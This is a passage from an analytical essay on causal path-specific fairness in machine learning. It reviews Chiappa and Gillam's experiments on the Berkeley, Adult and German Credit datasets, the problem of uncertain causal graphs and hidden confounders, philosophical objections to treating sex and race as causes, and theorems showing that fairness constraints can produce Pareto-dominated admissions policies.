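The Berkeley data cover 4,526 applicants. In the original records, the difference between men's and women's admission rates came entirely from their choice of department, so Chiappa and Gillam altered the decisions to favour men and penalise women directly. This was therefore the only one of the three tests in which the unfair path was known for certain. A model that used only department, and so could not reproduce the added bias, reached 67.9 per cent accuracy. Their method was meant to come close to that figure and reached 67.1 per cent. Reaching the higher accuracy of 71.6 per cent required reproducing the bias.

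The result is encouraging but indirect. Accuracy fell to about the right level, but the test did not measure the remaining bias. The college originally rejected 54.5 per cent of men and 69.6 per cent of women, so a model that always predicted rejection might also be fairly accurate. Chiappa and Gillam do not give the rejection rates after their alteration.

The Adult dataset contains census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Following Nabi and Shpitser's graph, Chiappa treated the direct path from sex to income and every path through marital status as unfair. Sex could still affect income fairly through education and work, but these two variables needed correcting because marital status influences them.

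With no penalty (β = 0), the corrected model was right 81.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as β rose, reaching 73.4 per cent at β = 10,000. Chiappa judged the model fair at β = 5,000, where accuracy was about 78 per cent, because the histograms of the latent variables for women and men looked similar by then. The figure of about 78 per cent for a fair model therefore depends on a rather informal test.

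The comparison with Nabi and Shpitser's method is more convincing. Their method scored 73.8 per cent even when the limit on the unfair effect was too loose to have any influence, and 73.4 per cent with a strict limit. Nearly all the loss therefore came from averaging over marital status, education and work rather than from the fairness limit.

About 76 per cent of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that ignores the records and predicts a low income for everybody is more accurate than both the rival method and Chiappa's own at the highest β. In 2018 Chiappa and Gillam described an accuracy of 73.98 per cent as that of a "dummy classifier". At the level judged fair, the corrected model keeps less than a third of the uncorrected model's advantage over always predicting a low income. Some loss is expected, because the incomes used to score the model partly result from influences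 that the graph labels unfair. But Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether the penalty had to remove so much information or whether a better one would remove less.

The German Credit dataset covers 1,000 loan applicants, 700 good risks and 300 bad. The unfair paths were the direct one from sex to credit risk and those through savings, housing and current account status. Accuracy stayed at 76.0 per cent for every β, six points above the accuracy from always predicting a good risk. In the 2018 version, Chiappa and Gillam took similar results as a sign that the model fitted these data well.

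A more likely explanation is that the data do not record sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release published after both papers, the old version has "severe errors" in its coding. Single men share a code with women who are not single, and the repository's original code table labelled that code as female. Researchers who relied on the table were therefore comparing men with a mixture of women and men. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the penalty would have little effect.

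Chiappa and Gillam could hardly have known this, but later researchers have less excuse. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many fairness researchers kept extracting sex from the variable years after the correction. Kareem and Çeliktaş still use it to measure discrimination against women in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026).

### Unknown graphs and hidden causes

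Chiappa's method takes the causal graph as given, but Zanna and Sano (2025) point out in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* that no verified graph exists for the Adult dataset. The Adult experiment can therefore show only that the method removes what is labeled unfair in Nabi and Shpitser's graph. Zanna and Sano had to generate artificial data, with the same variables and a graph of their own, to test ways of finding the graph, including asking a language model which variables cause which.

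Hidden confounders can also mislead the analysis, even when the arrows between the recorded variables are right. Suppose a college treats men and women identically, and its hard department admits 40 per cent of strong applicants and 10 per cent of weak ones. Half of the college's applicants of each sex are strong. All the women apply to the hard department, but only the strong men do, so it admits 40 per cent of its male applicants and 25 per cent of its female applicants. An analyst with no record of applicants' strength would wrongly infer a direct penalty of 15 percentage points against women.

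In such a case the direct effect is non-identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its size. In the 2018 preprint, Chiappa and Gillam suggested that a model with latent variables could learn the missing distributions anyway. The 2019 paper rightly drops this suggestion, because different hidden variables can fit the same data and imply different effects. Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the confounder or a good proxy for it. If that isn't possible, one can calculate bounds on the effect, or limit the effect along a larger set of paths that is identifiable, provided that all the paths have effects in the same direction. They reject deleting arrows until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success".

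Rho and colleagues developed the idea of bounds in 2025. Their algorithm samples many combinations of hidden variables and causal mechanisms that could have produced the data, computes the effect under each, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects, but on the COMPAS data some were too wide to be of much use. Being over 30 instead of under 30 changed the chance of a score above 5 by between −0.4 and +9.8 percentage points along the direct path, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Along the path through prior offences, the range was 5 to 24 points.

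These ranges still depend on the assumed graph. Nabi and Shpitser assumed a direct arrow from race to the COMPAS score, and estimated that being black instead of white multiplied the odds of a high score by 2.1 along that arrow. They had to imitate the score with their own model because the real one is secret. Rho and colleagues' graph has no such arrow, so the same effect is zero in their analysis.

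*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) audits a model against many causal graphs. The researchers resample the data repeatedly, run an algorithm that infers graphs from each sample, and collect every graph that fits. For the COMPAS data, this produced 1,061 graphs, or 352 after they excluded those in which other variables cause race, age or sex. They then change each person's sensitive attribute under every graph and count how often the model's decision changes.

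On the Adult dataset, the result depended on the background knowledge Valério and colleagues gave the algorithm. With none, they found no sign of discrimination, though with great uncertainty. When they ruled out arrows into sex, age, race and native country, they found, with high confidence, unfairness against women. That restriction is hard to dispute, so the second result seems better. However, they assume that there are no hidden variables. Rho and colleagues allow for hidden variables but used a single graph for each attribute they studied, so neither audit covers uncertainty about both the graph and hidden variables.

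Leaving an arrow out of a graph can distort the result far more than adding a superfluous one. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 loan applicants, added a direct penalty for women, and measured how many decisions would flip if sex changed along the forbidden paths. The figure was 43.0 per cent with the correct graph and 44.5 per cent with a superfluous arrow, but it fell to 1.2 per cent when the arrow from sex to the decision was left out. They propose that lenders publish their graph before using a model, so that nobody can rewrite it after a complaint. However, a lender that draws its own graph has an incentive to leave out the arrow from sex to the decision.

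## Objections to judging fairness by causal paths

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex is the wrong kind of thing to put at the start of a causal path. Better data cannot solve this problem, though it could in principle reveal a missing arrow or a hidden confounder.

### Sex and race as separable causes

Their argument has four steps:

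1. To separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through department choice, a causal model must assume that its mechanisms can change independently (modularity).
2. Many supposed effects of sex, including the departments that men and women tend to choose, are part of what sex is as a social status.
3. Changing part of what something is changes the thing itself.
4. So nobody can vary sex and its supposed effects separately, and the division into direct and indirect effects has little justification.

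Step 2 depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A thrown rock causes a window to break because the rock and the window exist separately and the throw comes first. Hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule rather than a cause of it, and removing one leaves a particle that behaves differently from water. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think practices such as Mass are part of a religion in the same way. A Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics gave up Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion.

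Their case for treating sex the same way starts from what makes sex discrimination wrong. It would be irrational and unkind for an admissions officer to reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, but it would not be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths and towards the humanities, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. The arrow from sex to admission is therefore objectionable only because of the social patterns that the graph shows as separate effects of sex.

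Department choice is one of those patterns. To calculate the direct effect, an evaluator may ask how many women the college would admit if women chose departments as men do. But in that world maths would no longer be a male subject, and admissions staff might not treat women as they do now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the answer is relevant to discrimination at the actual college.

The argument seems stronger for whole groups than for single applicants. A woman who applies to a mostly male department is still a woman, and it makes sense to ask whether the college would have admitted her if her form had listed her as male. The evaluator can also keep women's choices of department as they are and change only how the college treats the women, which disturbs the meaning of sex much less. The path from sex to department choice is harder to defend. Measuring it means asking what women would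 have chosen if they had been men, which is close to asking what they would choose in a different society.

One reply is that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, rejects it, partly because race can also affect an applicant's qualifications through earlier discrimination, regardless of what the current employer perceives. Weinberger argues instead that experimenters manipulate a signal of race, which they can do without changing anyone's race. In a 2004 study, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. The name mattered only because employers took it as a sign of race.

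This method works only if the experimenter can list the signals. Academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a male actor as Hillary Clinton and a female actor as Donald Trump. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, as a male politician would, but then any other gesture might need changing too. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals has no clear end, claims about the effect of gender have no clear causal meaning. The method also gives no way to separate race from class. In the college example, an experimenter can test the direct path by changing the sex on an application form, but the method helps little with the path through department choice, because no single signal made women choose as they did.

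Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think that Weinberger's reply reduces race to little more than appearance and ancestry, because it has to treat names, schools and neighbourhoods as mere signals of race. They accept that social facts are part of race and change the model instead. If a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, it does so both because the thing is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change a thing's colour without changing its shade, but this causes no trouble as long as colour and shade appear in separate models, one more detailed than the other. Race could likewise be a high-level summary of facts such as name, ancestry and schooling, in which case modularity would have to hold within each model but not between them.

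The two models must also predict at least roughly the same effects. Any change from a shade of red to a shade of blue should affect the bird in the same way. Race may not meet this condition, because changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV could have a different effect from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically black university. Mossé and colleagues treat this as an open and largely empirical question, and accept that someone must still judge which comparisons matter morally.

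Their reply supports the claim that race causes worse treatment, but it doesn't justify Chiappa and Isaac's graph. If department choice is part of what sex is, the two belong in separate models with no causal arrow between them. This removes the path A → D → Y, and the post's three admissions scenarios differ mainly in how to judge it.

Both sides of this dispute had assumed that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the assumption. The effect of race on a decision-maker is

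y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where y is the response to a file, 1 and 0 are two racial categories, and v and v′ are the other traits in each file. The traits can be identical, or they can differ as they typically do between the groups. In the invented college, comparing men and women who apply to the same departments gives a gap of 10 points, while letting their departments differ as they actually do gives 30. On Leavitt's account both figures can be causal effects, and the researcher has to argue for one of them.

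The choice of which traits to hold equal can change the result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were equal. This reply seems the best of the three because it doesn't require a narrow view of race, but it means there is no single effect of race to discover. It also treats department as a feature of the file and doesn't explain why women chose it. An evaluator who wants to know that would probably do better to study specific causes, such as the advice girls get at school, than to draw a single arrow from sex to department.

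### Who decides which paths are unfair

Even if sex and race can be causes, someone has to label the causal paths from them as fair or unfair. *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), an essay published by Phenomenal World two weeks after the post, quotes Chiappa and Gillam's preprint and argues that these labels add nothing to a moral verdict people have already reached.

Correcting a decision means comparing a person with a counterpart of another race. Jamal, a black student at the mostly black Pomona High School, has a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, might be:

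- a student at Pomona with the same 3.7
- a student at Pomona with 3.9, adjusted for the gap between black and white students there
- a student at the mostly white school nearby with 3.82, adjusted for the national gap

Whether Jamal has suffered discrimination depends on which Greg he is compared with, because an employer who requires a 3.85 GPA would call back only the Greg with a 3.9. Phenomenal World argues that causal facts cannot settle which comparison is right, because each gap is as real as the others. People also have no moral convictions that distinguish school gaps from national ones. They judge that an outcome is wrong and then label the causal paths fair or unfair to match. They keep the labels if the corrected decisions look right and change them if not, so causal reasoning seems to add nothing to their judgment.

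The point about counterparts is only half right. The first Greg is the right comparison if race has no unfair effect on grades, the second if it unfairly lowers grades within a school, and the third if its influence on which school a student attends is unfair as well. Labelling the paths as fair or unfair therefore narrows the choice. A raw gap is also not a causal effect, since the one at Pomona may partly reflect which white students go there. Choosing between school, state and national figures is therefore partly a statistical problem of finding which best estimates the effect of race on Jamal's grades.

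But some choices of counterpart are plainly moral. In 2020 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. Both the majority and the dissenters asked what would have happened if he had been a woman. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. As Mossé and colleagues point out, the answer depends on whether to hold sexual orientation fixed, which is partly a normative question.

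Chiappa and Isaac would accept much of this, since they concede that labelling takes ethical and sociological judgement. The disagreement is about whether a graph is still useful once people have made those judgements.

Labelling causal paths as fair or unfair still seems useful, because a verdict about an outcome does not determine the labels. Two people can agree that the college's 30-point gap is wrong but want different remedies, because one blames the admissions staff and the other blames social pressure on women. Someone who objects to the whole gap but also believes that women chose their departments freely has to give up one of these views or explain what else is wrong with the path through department. People can still adjust the labels until they get the answer they want, but a published graph makes this easier to notice. Among the critics, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers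 should state their assumptions about how society works, though they want diagrams of what a social category consists of, and Phenomenal World grants that drawing a causal diagram might help public debate.

The essay instead starts from the outcomes that a racially just procedure would produce. Its example is Stuyvesant, an elite public school in New York that had admitted fewer than ten black students. In the essay's view, anyone who has decided what such schools are for, and how much racial balance they need, can quickly judge those numbers. That may be true, but people disagree about that purpose, and the city cannot learn from a judgement about the numbers whether to change the admissions test or the primary schools.

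A stronger objection concerns who has to prove that a path is unfair. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a National Academy of Sciences report on American policing that found abundant research on racial disparities but often little quantitative data on whether race causally influences policing. If every path counts as fair until someone proves otherwise, a lack of data favours the institution under examination. It would be safer to let people outside the institution contest whether a path is fair, and to treat disputed paths as unresolved.

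### Rules that can harm the people they protect

Suppose now that the graph is right and everyone agrees on the labels. A rule that blocks the unfair paths may still have bad consequences. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college with a limited number of places that values each applicant by

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0)

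Here x is the applicant's record, the target group is one the college wants to admit more of, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on diversity. People may disagree about λ. An admissions policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if some other policy, limited to the same number of places, is better under everyone's choice of λ.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that path-specific fairness almost always leads to a dominated policy. Their theorem has several conditions:

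- Everyone agrees which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, and each group can contain some who are worth admitting.
- Applicants' values, both actual and counterfactual, vary smoothly, without clusters of people at exactly the same value.
- The fairness rule applies separately to a finite number of categories of applicant, at least two of which can occur in every group.

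"Almost always" is used in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but a slight change in the population would eliminate them. An efficient policy admits the best applicants in each group, so the college can choose only one cut-off per group. These cut-offs are too few to meet both the limit on places and the fairness requirement for each category, except by coincidence.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them. A third of the applicants are in the target group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. They treat the influence of race through preparation as fair, but the influence of opportunities on scores by other routes, such as access to test coaching, as unfair. With λ at ¼, being in the target group counts as much as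 a chance of graduating that is 25 percentage points higher.

The best policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of admission. It would admit about 16,700 people from the target group. The college could admit the same number by taking the top half of each group by test score, and the class would be better prepared. Slightly lowering the target group's cut-off and raising the other group's would then produce more diversity and more graduates than the lottery.

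The proof that the rule forces a lottery is short. Fairness requires the applicant with the best chance of admission to have the same chance as the average among that applicant's possible counterparts in the other group. No counterpart can have a better chance, so the average matches only if every counterpart has the same chance. In the simulation a counterpart could have any test score, so everyone in the other group must have that chance. The same reasoning then applies to the first group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no influence on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

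This is a serious problem, because the lottery ignores preparation even though the college regarded that path as fair. But the problem arises only when the counterparts are uncertain. If a test lowers every woman's score by exactly five points, the college can require 72 from men and 67 from women. That rule is fair along the path and may also be efficient. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect real effects to vary between people, which seems right.

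The lottery also depends on applying the requirement in both directions. A college could give each woman the average admission chance of her possible male counterparts and leave men's chances unchanged without ever being forced into a lottery. The strict definition also requires the college to treat each man as it would have treated his possible female counterparts. Versions that condition on less than the full record, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, don't force a lottery either, although their policies are typically still dominated.

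Another reply is that a policy is dominated only for people who care about graduates and diversity in the way the formula describes. Someone who thinks the college owes each applicant a decision free of discrimination, whatever this does to the totals, does not share those priorities. That person could accept some loss of graduates and diversity, though probably not a lottery.

Returning to comparisons of error rates would not avoid the problem, since Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a similar result for equal error rates. Their theorems concern decision rules, so they do not affect the use of graphs to find out where a disparity comes from. Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer to drop the fairness constraint and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. That policy sets a separate cut-off for each group, which colleges could not do where the law forbids them to use race.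 It also requires estimates of how admission would affect each applicant, which is a causal question, and somebody has to choose λ, the weight given to diversity.
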